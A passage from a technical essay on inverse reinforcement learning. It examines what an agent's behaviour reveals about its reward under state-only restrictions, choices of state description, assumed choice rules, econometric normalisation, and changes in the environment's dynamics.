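The observer does not know the overall level of the values in each class. Skalse and colleagues note that the value function of any known policy uniquely determines a state-only reward, since the reward in a state is that state's value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. An observer who learned the value of one state in each class could therefore work out the whole reward.

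All this assumes that the agent's reward is state-only. In the four-place example with the option to stay, the behaviour fits a one-dimensional family of state-only rewards but a four-dimensional family of state-action rewards. Behaviour that satisfies all five restrictions is some evidence for the assumption, because most behaviour would fail them. But an agent whose reward is a shaped, action-dependent version of the state-only one would satisfy them too. Skalse and colleagues remark that the choice of the reward's arguments is usually a formality for someone modelling a task, but for someone inferring a reward from data it is an assumption about the agent that may not be warranted.

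### Exactly optimal agents

The counts above rely on equations derived from how often a soft-optimal agent takes each action. An exactly optimal agent's behaviour provides only inequalities, of the kind Ng and Russell derived. If two state-only rewards satisfy these inequalities, so does any sum of positive multiples of the two. The rewards that fit therefore form a convex cone, which contains every surviving shaping and positive rescaling of any reward in it, and usually much more. Cao and colleagues conclude that very little can be said about an exactly optimal agent's reward.

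If an agent in the four-place example without the option to stay strictly prefers the Café to the Library and Home to the Office, we can infer only that the Café has a higher reward than the Library and that Home has a higher reward than the Office. The Café's advantage could be 0.001 or a million. These inequalities don't remove any of the reward's four dimensions, whereas the soft-optimal agent's frequencies remove two. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four possible strictly optimal policies. Each policy corresponds to a cone of rewards, and together the four cones cover all state-only rewards except those with ties.

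Linking all the states does not turn these inequalities into equations. Suppose that the agent can also stay, and that it always goes from Home or the Office to the Café, stays at the Café once it is there, and goes from the Library to Home. Working through the values shows that this policy is strictly optimal exactly when

$$R(\text{Café}) > R(\text{Home}) > R(\text{Office}) \quad\text{and}\quad R(\text{Library}) < 0.9\,R(\text{Café}) + 0.1\,R(\text{Home}).$$

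Even if we fix the constant and the scale by setting the Café's reward to 1 and Home's to 0, the Office's reward can be any negative number, and the Library's can be anything below 0.9. The agent behaves the same way whether the Library's reward is 0.8 or minus a million. At 0.8, the Library has a much higher reward than Home, but the agent still leaves it for Home because the Café is one step further on.

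## What counts as a state

A state-only reward rules out 12 of the 16 policies for the four places, but only because each state includes only the agent's current location. If the states included slightly more information, a state-only reward would rule out none of them.

### Recording where the agent came from

Suppose we split each place in two, so that "Café reached from Home" and "Café reached from the Office" are different states. This gives eight states, each with the same two moves as before.

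From Home, the agent chooses between the Café reached from Home and the Library reached from Home. From the Office, it chooses between the Café reached from the Office and the Library reached from the Office. These are now four different states, so preferring the Café in one case and the Library in the other is no longer a contradiction. The same is true of the choices made at the Café and the Library, so each of the 16 policies is strictly optimal for some state-only reward.

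The night watchman's round, for example, is strictly optimal if the reward is 1 at the Café reached from Home, the Office reached from the Café, the Library reached from the Office and Home reached from the Library, and 0 in the other four states. He collects 1 at every step, so each rewarded state is worth 10. The others are worth 9, because from them he rejoins the round and starts collecting rewards one step later.

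The split also makes rewards harder to infer. The eight states form four linked classes, so the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent now leaves four dimensions of the reward function free instead of two. Suppose the Café gives a reward of 1, wherever the agent came from, and every other state gives 0. We could change the 1 to −8 and add a reward of 10 for being at Home or the Office after a visit to the Café. The 10 comes a step later, so it is discounted to 9 at the time of the visit. The visit is still worth 1 in total, and the behaviour stays the same. So behaviour can no longer show even that the Café has a higher reward than the Library, which it could before the split.

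A reward for the Café reached from Home is a reward for moving from Home to the Café, given one step late. With the eight states, there is one reward for each permitted move, as there was with state-action rewards, and both kinds of reward have four free dimensions.

The restriction still excludes some policies, but they are now policies that depend on the previous place. Home reached from the Café and Home reached from the Library offer the same two next states, so a strictly optimal agent must make the same choice in both. The same pattern continues if the states record more of the past:

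| Each state records | States | Deterministic policies | Strictly optimal for some state-only reward | Free dimensions for a soft-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current place | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| The last two places | 8 | 256 | 16 | 4 |
| The last three places | 16 | 65,536 | 256 | 8 |

In every row, the policies that fit are those that do not depend on the earliest recorded place, except through its effect on which moves are available. Their share of all policies shrinks as the record gets longer, but only because a longer record also allows more complicated policies. Behaviour that depends only on the last three places will always fit once a fourth is recorded.

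Describing states in more detail can never exclude a behaviour that a coarser description allowed, or narrow down the reward. Any reward defined on the coarse states can also be defined on the finer ones by ignoring the extra detail.

### The whole history as the state

We can add information to the state until it records the whole history, including the actions. Different histories then never lead to the same state, because each new history contains the one before it. Every choice is therefore between states that appear in no other choice, so no preferences can conflict.

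To build a reward for a given deterministic policy, we can use the method from the section on excluded behaviours, which was to choose the values first and then solve for the reward. Let $V(h) = 1$ if the last action in the history $h$ is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and $V(h) = 0$ otherwise. (The history in which nothing has happened yet also gets 1.) After any history, the policy's action leads to a value of 1 and every other action to a value of 0. This holds even if the results are random, since the new history records the action itself. The best available next value is therefore always 1, and the formula $R(h) = V(h) - \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(h')]$ gives

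$$R(h) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma & \text{if the last action followed the policy},\\ -\gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent gets 0.1 after each action that follows the policy and −0.9 after each action that doesn't. Adding 0.9 to both rewards turns them into 1 and 0 and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. This is Shah's construction, except that the agent gets the 1 for being in the history that results from the policy's action, not for taking the action. So if histories count as states, Shah's utility function was already a state-only reward.

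The restriction doesn't constrain soft-optimal agents either. Each measured log-odds compares histories that appear in no other choice, so we can choose values to match any frequencies, as long as the action probabilities don't come arbitrarily close to zero. One number remains free for each history at which the agent has to choose.

The history has to include the agent's actions. If it recorded only the situations the agent had been in, twitching and lying still could produce the same history, and once again no state-only reward would make twitching strictly best for the creature that only twitches.

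Restricting rewards to states can rule out behaviour only if different histories lead to the same state, and even then it may rule out nothing. For example, if an agent chooses once between two places and then stays where it is, many histories end in the same state, differing only in how long the agent has been there. Either choice is still consistent with some reward that depends only on the state.

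### Adding auxiliary states

Textbooks often treat rewards on states, on state-action pairs and on transitions as interchangeable. An exercise in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* asks readers to convert one kind into another without changing the optimal policies. One solution, in Busa's *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (2017), inserts an extra state, called a pre-state, into every transition. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ now leads to a pre-state meaning "about to arrive at $s'$ from $s$ by action $a$", with the probability that $s'$ had before. The only action available there leads to $s'$. The ordinary states give no reward, and the pre-state gives $\gamma^{-1/2}R(s,a,s')$.

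Each original step now takes two steps, so the new discount factor is $\gamma^{1/2}$, or about 0.949 in the example. A reward of 1 for moving from Home to the Café becomes a reward of about 1.054 in the pre-state between them, which is worth 1 when discounted back to the moment the agent leaves Home. Busa uses this construction to turn rewards on transitions into state-action rewards, but the construction also yields state-only rewards, because the agent has no choice to make in a pre-state.

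With pre-states, the four places become twelve states, and all 16 policies are strictly optimal for some state-only reward. A soft-optimal agent's frequencies still give only four numbers, which leaves eight of the twelve rewards free. Pre-states also bring back a form of redistribution across next states, which state-only rewards normally rule out. If an agent that sets out for the Café ends up at the Library half the time, two pre-states follow the same action with equal probability. Raising the reward in one and lowering it by the same amount in the other does not change behaviour.

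A designer can add auxiliary states freely, since the designer decides what they mean. But someone inferring a reward may have no data about those states, so Skalse and colleagues treat the restriction to states as an assumption about the agent.

Suppose the paths from Home and the Office to the Library are muddy, and the agent gets −1 for walking along either of them and 0 for anything else. With $\lambda = 1$, it goes to the Café 73% of the time from both places. If an observer records only the four places, a state-only reward fits perfectly, with the Library about 1.11 below the Café. The observer will conclude that the agent dislikes the Library, when it only dislikes the mud, and will wrongly expect it to be reluctant to stay there. If only the path from the Office were muddy, the agent would choose the Café 50% of the time from Home and 73% from the Office. No reward for the four places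 fits these frequencies, so the observer would at least discover that the record left something out.

The observer could guard against such mistakes by adding the paths to the model as hidden states. But a model with a hidden state for every move fits any set of frequencies, so the observed frequencies can't show that it is wrong.

### Broome on dividing outcomes

Philosophers have run into the same difficulty with preferences. John Broome discusses it in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Filipović (2024) sets out Broome's argument from this example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation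 of the Outcomes*.

With three outcomes, Maurice's preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's. But his explanation is reasonable, so one might want to count staying at home as two outcomes, depending on whether it is cowardly. His preferences are then no longer circular. He most prefers staying at home without being a coward, then visiting Rome, then going mountaineering, and last staying at home as a coward.

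But the same redescription removes all circular preferences. Filipović's example is Herb, who wants only a good return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about particular pairs. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular either.

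Broome used this against moderate Humeanism, which he describes in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Humeans believe that no preference is irrational by itself, and moderate Humeans add that some combinations are, such as circular ones. If people may divide outcomes however they like, this addition rules out no pattern of choices, just as the claim that an agent maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour.

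Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. He calls such a difference a justifier, and ties it to whether the difference makes one outcome better than the other. Another version of the remedy allows any division of outcomes but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition. The example of the four places shows why. We could refuse to split the Café by where the agent came from, or split it and require both halves to have the same reward. Either way the Café has one reward, and if we treat the other places the same way, we exclude the same twelve policies.

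Under this rule, whether the watchman has a goal over states depends on whether it is rational for him to care which place he checked last. Every version of the rule requires someone to judge which preferences are rational, but Humeans believe that a single preference cannot be judged rational or irrational.

### Objections to Broome's proposal

Filipović argues that it is hard to say what counts as a justifier without already knowing which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he turned down mountaineering he would spend the day watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's dislike of Fiat next to Volkswagen isn't one too. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice might reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

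James Dreier proposed in 1996 to test people like Maurice by asking about choices they could never face. For example, Maurice could be asked to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative is Rome. He can't choose between these, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is cowardly. But he can imagine the comparison, and he must prefer staying at home if his redescribed preferences are to be transitive.

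Similarly, when we split the four places, the agent never chooses between the Café reached from Home and the Library reached from the Office, because they belong to different linked classes. Its behaviour therefore doesn't determine their relative value. Dreier's test adds constraints on exactly these comparisons, which choices don't reveal. An agent could report such preferences, but someone who only watches it can always assume whichever ones make its behaviour consistent. Filipović objects that even reports would not help enough, since Herb could sincerely give all the right answers.

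Mamou (2020) proposed that the description of a decision must already include everything the agent cares about, so that nobody can add distinctions afterwards to excuse circular preferences. But Herb cares about which shares are offered together, so the description would distinguish his outcomes on that basis from the start. Filipović concludes that any rule based only on the agent's interests will be too permissive, and that any rule that overrides them needs a separate theory of what is worth caring about.

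Filipović also argues that the redescription weakens the coherence argument. After Maurice has paid to exchange mountaineering for Rome and Rome for staying at home, a trader can offer him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he began. His redescribed preferences contain no circle, yet he still loses money. Broome replies that the trader has changed what Maurice has, as if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has used no trick and no knowledge that Maurice lacks. He thinks the argument from lost money works only if outcomes are things people can exchange, described without reference to what they turned down.

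Filipović would keep this coarse description and accept that circular preferences are sometimes rational. But his rule allows outcomes to differ in their history. Following an example of Dreier's, he counts $100 stolen and $100 received as a gift as different outcomes, because a person could end up with either one regardless of the alternatives. Under this rule, we couldn't divide Maurice's outcomes, but we could still divide the Café according to where the agent came from.

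### Fixing the states in advance

An observer who chooses how to describe the states after watching the agent can find a description under which its behaviour fits a reward on states. The restriction to states can exclude something only if the observer settles the description beforehand, preferably by a rule that doesn't refer to the behaviour.

Restricting rewards to states rules out almost no reward functions if a state is the complete physical state of the world, though that seems the least arbitrary choice. In classical mechanics, the exact state of a closed system determines its whole past. A twitch moves the surrounding air, so a reward function that depends on the exact positions of the molecules can reward the creature for having just twitched. Even a much rougher physical description will include footprints, used coffee cups and the contents of the agent's memory. If the watchman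 signs a logbook at each place, the present state includes a record of where he has been.

We might instead define the state as what the agent can currently observe. If the watchman sees the same room however he arrived, the Café is one state and his round doesn't fit. But an agent's current observation often isn't enough to predict what follows. For example, two corridors may look identical but lead to different rooms. The results from earlier sections then don't apply, because they assume the next state depends only on the current state and action. A common solution is to define the state as the agent's probabilities for the hidden facts, given everything it has observed. Histories that leave it with the same probabilities then count as the same state, so restricting rewards to states can still exclude something.

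This rule is sensitive to small changes in what the agent can see. Suppose the watchman has a clock, so that each state consists of a place and a time. He starts at Home at step 0. A reward of 1 for being at the Café at step 1, the Office at step 2, the Library at step 3, Home at step 4, and so on, makes his round strictly better than every other route. If each action has only one possible result, the same method works for any fixed route from a known start. A state-only reward still can't make him prefer the Café from Home and the Library from the Office at the same time of night, but he is never in both places at once, so nobody watching his round could see him break this rule.

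A third possibility is to use the simplest description that predicts the dynamics, treating two histories as one state if the same actions would have the same results after both. The Café is then one state whether it is reached from Home or from the Office, as in the original example. However, the Café and the Library also offer the same moves. If the description only has to predict its own next state, we can merge them too, then merge Home with the Office, and finally merge everything into a single state that always follows itself, which makes the predictions always correct but useless.

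To prevent this, we have to say which facts the description must predict. The simplest description has four states if it must predict only the name of the current place, and eight if it must also predict the name of the previous place. The usual definition of equivalent states in a Markov decision process also requires them to have the same reward, but the reward is what the observer is trying to find out.

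This rule still seems the most promising of the three. The observer has to choose the relevant facts, but can do so before seeing the agent, and the dynamics then determine which parts of the past the states must record. Suppose the observer wants to predict whether each door is locked, and a door is more likely to be open the longer it has gone unchecked. The simplest description must then include the time since the last visit to each place. A reward for locked doors could explain why the watchman visits each place in turn, using states that the observer had defined before the watchman began his round.

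## What is assumed about how the agent chooses

What a state-only reward rules out depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices, even if the observer fixes the states in advance. In the example with four places, an agent that strictly prefers the best action in every place can follow only four of the 16 deterministic policies. An agent that ignores its reward can follow any of the 16, so restricting rewards to states rules out nothing.

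### What the noise adds

When a soft-optimal agent with $\lambda = 1$ goes to the Café 71% of the time, the observer learns the size of the gap in value from the 29% of the time that it chooses the worse option. An exactly optimal agent never chooses the worse option, so its choices show only which option is better. Economists call information about the order of options ordinal and information about the size of the gaps cardinal, and in these models all the cardinal information comes from the noise in the agent's choices.

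To convert frequencies into gaps, the observer has to assume a distribution for the noise. A soft-optimal agent behaves as if each option's value included a random shock from a Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, a frequency of 71% indicates a gap of 0.90 and a frequency of 98% indicates a gap of 3.89, which is 4.3 times as large. If the shocks instead come from a normal distribution with the same variance, the gaps are 1.00 and 3.73, and the larger is 3.7 times the smaller.

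The shape of the noise also affects which behaviours a state-only reward excludes. Suppose the fruit trader swaps apples with odds of 2 to 1 and quinces with odds of 3 to 1. A state-only reward then requires odds of 1 to 6 for pears if the shocks are Gumbel, and about 1 to 6.4 if they are normal. So if a state-only reward fits the trader's choices under one assumption, none fits them under the other.

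Some exclusions depend less on the noise. Home and the Office offer the same two destinations, so an agent with a state-only reward must choose the Café equally often from both if the shocks have the same distribution in both places, whatever that distribution is. But if the agent may be noisier in one place than in the other, the frequencies can differ. For example, choosing the Café 71% of the time from Home and 60% from the Office fits a Café worth 1 more than the Library, with $\lambda = 1$ at Home and $\lambda \approx 2.2$ at the Office. The two frequencies only have to favour the same destination, which is all we could require of an exactly optimal agent.

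### When λ is unknown

Behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward and the weight $\lambda$ separately, so van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting $\lambda$ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can still find the ratio between two gaps in value for the same agent, but can't compare one agent's gaps with another's. For example, two agents may both go to the Café 71% of the time even though one cares ten times as much about the Café as the other and is ten times as noisy.

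The two would respond differently if we added a reward of 1 at the Library. If the Café gives 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the agent would then go to each place half the time. If the Café gives 10 and $\lambda = 10$, it would still go to the Café 69% of the time.

So far we have assumed that $\lambda$ is positive. If it were negative, the choice rule would make the agent take worse actions more often, and the agent that goes to the Café 71% of the time would dislike the Café. We can infer the direction of an agent's preferences only by assuming that it tends to choose what it prefers.

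### When the choice rule is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming a choice rule. They were concerned with learning what people want, and people deviate from rationality in systematic ways. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of an agent's rationality and biases. The observer has to infer the planner and the reward together.

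1. At best, the observer knows the agent's whole policy and its environment. Every pair of a planner and a reward that yields this policy then fits the evidence equally well.
2. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy.
3. A natural way to choose among the pairs is to prefer the simplest, where the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
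4. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Three pairs add very little to the policy. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. The last reverses both parts of the greedy pair, so that the planner seeks the lowest immediate reward and the policy's actions are the ones with the lowest.
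6. The pair that we would consider correct adds much more, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour one of the three empty explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann state that the argument requires a programming language in which operations such as finding a maximum have short programs. Without this condition, someone could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest description. They present the sixth step as a conjecture and support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In one experiment on choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

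A separate part of the argument does not need the conjecture. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so if $p$ and $R$ explain the behaviour, $-p$ and $-R$ explain it equally well. The second description is longer only by the few symbols needed to write two minus signs. Even if the correct pair were simpler than every empty one, simplicity would not distinguish it from a perfectly perverse agent with the opposite goal.

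Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with zero reward is still among the simplest if the measure includes running time. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours a greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three of their examples, but a pair could then use zero reward in some states and a greedy planner in the others.

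### State-only rewards and the reversed sign

Armstrong and Mindermann allow rewards to depend on the action. Restricting rewards to states excludes their greedy pairs, which reward particular actions. But zero is a state-only reward, so an agent with no preferences can still follow any policy. The negative of a state-only reward is also state-only, so the reversal of sign is still possible.

Suppose an agent always chooses the Café and always goes back Home. It may have a reward of 1 at these two places and seek the highest return, or a reward of −1 there and seek the lowest. If the observer allows for both kinds of agent, behaviour no longer shows whether the agent likes the Café. Restricting rewards to states still excludes 12 of the 16 policies, because agents that seek the lowest return can strictly prefer only the same four policies as agents that seek the highest.

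A variant of the greedy planner works with state-only rewards. This short-sighted agent always moves to the next state with the highest expected reward. It can follow exactly the policies that are strictly optimal for a far-sighted agent with some state-only reward, because the far-sighted agent's values can serve as its rewards. In the earlier fruit-trading example, a reward of 1 for holding a pear made the pear worth 10, the quince 9 and the apple 8.1 to a far-sighted trader. A short-sighted trader with rewards of 10, 9 and 8.1 makes the same swaps. We cannot tell from these swaps whether the trader likes quinces more than apples or only wants them as a step towards pears.

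### How little we could assume

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People often agree about what someone else wants, although the argument applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions about planners and rewards would be enough, and that data could supply the rest.

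*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that an observer who wrongly believes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies, provided the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The agent's action frequencies may otherwise follow any rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the expected return if the agent acts optimally afterwards and $\beta$ measures how reliably it chooses. The inferred reward has the correct optimal policies because the observer still identifies the best action in each state, although it misjudges how much better some actions are than others.

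The assumption excludes both the perverse agent and the agent that ignores its reward. The observer can then tell which options the agent prefers, but not by how much, and so knows about as much as someone watching an exactly optimal agent. I think this is the strongest reply to the argument from unknown planners, because few people would call an agent's most frequent choice its least preferred.

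The assumption can still fail, for example when someone prefers the Library but goes to the Café out of habit, or when a smoker wants to quit but keeps smoking.

Some soft-optimal agents break it too, because they value having options. Suppose an agent with $\lambda = 1$ chooses between a room with a reward of 1 and one exit, and a room with no reward and ten exits. Every exit leads to the same corridor. Choosing at random among ten exits earns an entropy bonus of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so the agent goes to the second room 76% of the time. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the second room has the higher reward.

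Evidence about how the agent makes its decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but calling is rational in either case, given what she believes. Her decision procedure would show whether she was estimating the cards or Bob's mood, if we could tell what each part represented.

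Without such evidence, observing more behaviour does not help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability. We can use either theory to predict what the agent will do, but the choice matters if we want to help the agent get what it wants, because the best outcome under a reward is the worst under its negative.

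### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate also work out which mistakes about the choice rule the standard models tolerate. A model tolerates a mistake if the observer still always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. They consider two kinds of equivalence, having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution across next states.

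| The observer assumes that the agent is | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| exactly optimal, taking every optimal action | None | Cannot find the ranking even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any about the frequencies, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
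| soft-optimal | No simple description | Only a wrong $\lambda$ |

The model of exact optimality is not robust to any error in its assumption about how the agent chooses, because it counts every action as evidence that the action is optimal. If the agent habitually makes even one mistake, the inferred set of optimal actions is wrong. The noisy models are robust to a wrong $\beta$ or $\lambda$, because this only rescales the inferred reward or changes it in some other way that preserves the ranking.

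Other evidence suggests that mistakes outside this table can be serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which assuming the wrong choice rule caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the assumed rule became more accurate. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues finding that mistakes about which options the agent has can be catastrophic. For example, if the Library is closed and the observer doesn't know it, an agent that always goes to the Café will seem to strongly prefer the Café.

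### A wrong discount factor

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor in general. Skalse and Abate prove this for any choice rule under which shaping doesn't affect behaviour, except when the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next. The result holds because shaping depends on the discount factor. Adding 9 for entering the Café and −10 for leaving it, as in the earlier example, makes no difference to an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, but it can change which policies are optimal for an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$.

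Skalse and Abate expect the optimal policies to be similar if the assumed discount factor is close to the true one, but leave that case to further work. How similar they are depends largely on which of the rewards that fit the behaviour the observer chooses. If the true discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9, a potential of 10 at the Café creates a spurious gain of 0.1 per visit, while a potential of 1000 creates a gain of 10.

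Restricting rewards to states removes most of these potentials, and Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may no longer hold when the set of possible rewards is smaller. Those results don't hold for the four places. If the agent chooses the Café over the Library with odds of 4 to 1 and $\lambda = 1$, an observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ instead of 0.9 will estimate the difference in reward as 2.77 instead of 1.54. The difference between Home and the Office changes by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

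This protection disappears if the agent can also stay where it is. For the earlier agent, with a reward of 1 at the Café and 0 elsewhere, the same formula with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives an inferred reward about 1.9 higher at the Café than at Home, and about 0.4 lower at the Library than at Home. The true rewards at the Library and Home are equal. The agent avoids the Library because the Café is two steps away from there, but an observer who underestimates the agent's patience attributes this to a lower reward at the Library. The fit is still perfect, since the test for a state-only reward does not involve $\gamma$, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data.

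### Normalisation in econometrics

Economists encountered these problems before machine learning researchers did. In 1987, John Rust modelled decisions about when to replace a bus engine, using a model in which each option's payoff includes a random shock. Kang cites a 1994 work by Rust on what such models can identify, and credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that choices determine rewards only up to shaping. Cao and colleagues later gave the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents.

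To get a unique reward, the analyst fixes three things in advance: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the reward of one anchor action in each state. In Rust's model, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang shows how the calculation works when the anchor's reward is zero and $\lambda = 1$. Writing $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$, the choice rule gives

$$V(s) = -\log \pi(a_s|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a_s\right].$$

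$V$ is the only unknown in this equation, which has only one bounded solution. If the agent seldom takes the anchor action in some state, $-\log \pi(a_s|s)$ is large and the state has a high value, because better actions must be available there. Once $V$ is known, the formula for a soft-optimal agent's reward gives the reward for every other action.

The discount factor can't be determined from behaviour alone, because that formula gives a reward that fits the behaviour for every choice of $\gamma$. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore treat it as known, and note that inferring it from choices takes further assumptions or other sources of information. The shock distribution is just as hard to check, because Gumbel shocks can explain every fully mixed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* notes that if the agent chooses in some other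 way, the method still returns a single, well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's.

An anchor action works badly if the agent rarely takes it, or if no action has an obvious reward. A recent paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, therefore makes the more general assumption that the average reward under a reference policy is known. In medicine, for instance, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply this average. The analyst then estimates how often the agent takes each action and solves one linear equation for the reward. In the paper's experiments, the method remained accurate as the number of actions grew, and recovered rewards better than an earlier method that relied on an anchor action.

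Kang distinguishes a normalisation, such as an anchor, from a restriction on which preferences the model can represent. Every fully mixed policy fits some reward with a given anchor, so no behaviour can show that the anchor is wrong. Requiring rewards to depend only on states is a restriction, and most behaviour fits no such reward. When all the states are linked and each action leads to a single next state, this restriction can replace the anchor and determine the reward up to a constant. But the analyst still has to supply the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks.

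## Watching the agent in more than one environment

Two rewards that explain the agent's past behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour when the environment changes. If they do, at least one prediction is wrong, and watching the agent after the change can show which reward to discard.

### Shaping after a change in the dynamics

Suppose the agent in the four places chooses between a left road and a right road. From Home or the Office, the left road leads to the Café and the right road to the Library. From the Café or the Library, the left road leads Home and the right road to the Office. The Café gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An observer infers a shaped version of this reward, with a potential of 10 at the Café. Then someone swaps the two roads from Home.

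If the observer defined the shaped reward on transitions, the agent gets 9 for entering the Café by any road and −9 for leaving it. After the swap, the right road from Home is worth $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$ more than the left, the same difference as under the original reward. The prediction is therefore correct, as the theorem by Ng and colleagues guarantees for all dynamics.

If the observer wrote it as a state-action reward, the 9 is attached to taking the left road from Home, because that road used to lead to the Café. After the swap, the left road still gives a reward of 9 but now leads to the Library. The right road gives 0 and leads to the Café, where leaving gives a reward of −9. The left road now seems better by $9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 17.1$, so the observer wrongly predicts that the agent will go to the Library.

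Fu and colleagues made this point for deterministic dynamics. Shaping is harmless in every environment only if the reward can depend on the state the agent actually reaches. A state-action reward contains an average over the next states under the old dynamics, and that average is no longer a shaping term after the dynamics change.

The reward $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$, which restates the policy, is an extreme case. Its formula contains no transition probabilities, so a soft-optimal agent with this reward would follow the same policy in every environment. If the agent took the left road from Home 71% of the time before the swap, it would still do so afterwards under this reward, whereas under a reward of 1 at the Café it would take the right road 71% of the time.

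### How much the observer has to know

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's behaviour. They proved that these rewards all predict the same behaviour under all slightly different dynamics only if the data determine the reward up to an added constant. The agents may face safety constraints, which are limits on expected costs, and the theorem covers every setting of those limits. One agent's behaviour leaves as many free numbers in a state-action reward as there are states. In an environment with more than one state, it is therefore never enough to support such predictions without further assumptions about the reward.

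This standard is strict because it counts any difference in how often the agent takes an action. But even a small change in the dynamics can cause large errors. Suppose that, instead of the swap, the left road from Home leads to the Library 1% of the time. If the potential at the Café is 10, the state-action reward overvalues the left road by only 0.09. If the potential is 1000, it overvalues the road by 9, and the behaviour in the original environment does not limit how large the potential can be.

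Constraints add a further ambiguity. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent gets a reward of 0 for one action and 2 for another. With $\lambda = 1$ it would take the second action 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%, so the agent takes that action 75% of the time. It would do the same if the second action gave 200. An observer who doesn't know about the rule will infer a reward difference of about 1.1 and wrongly predict that lifting the rule would change nothing.

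### Redistribution after a change in the dynamics

Defining rewards on transitions keeps shaping harmless, but it also allows reward to be redistributed across next states, which preserves an action's expected reward only under the old transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any old and new dynamics, we can choose any expected rewards for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, and some redistribution of the true reward will produce exactly those values under the new dynamics.

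For example, suppose an agent that sets out for the Café reaches it half the time and otherwise ends up at the Library. After road repairs, it reaches the Café 60% of the time. The true rewards are 1 for reaching the Café and 0 for the Library.

| Reward for reaching the Café | Reward for ending up at the Library | Average before the repairs | Average after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
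| 498 | −497 | 0.5 | 100 |
| −502 | 503 | 0.5 | −100 |

This always works because the old behaviour constrains only one weighted sum of the rewards for the possible next states, with the old probabilities as weights. The new probabilities give a second weighted sum. Two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so we can choose rewards that give both sums any values we like. A smaller change in the probabilities still works, but requires larger rewards.

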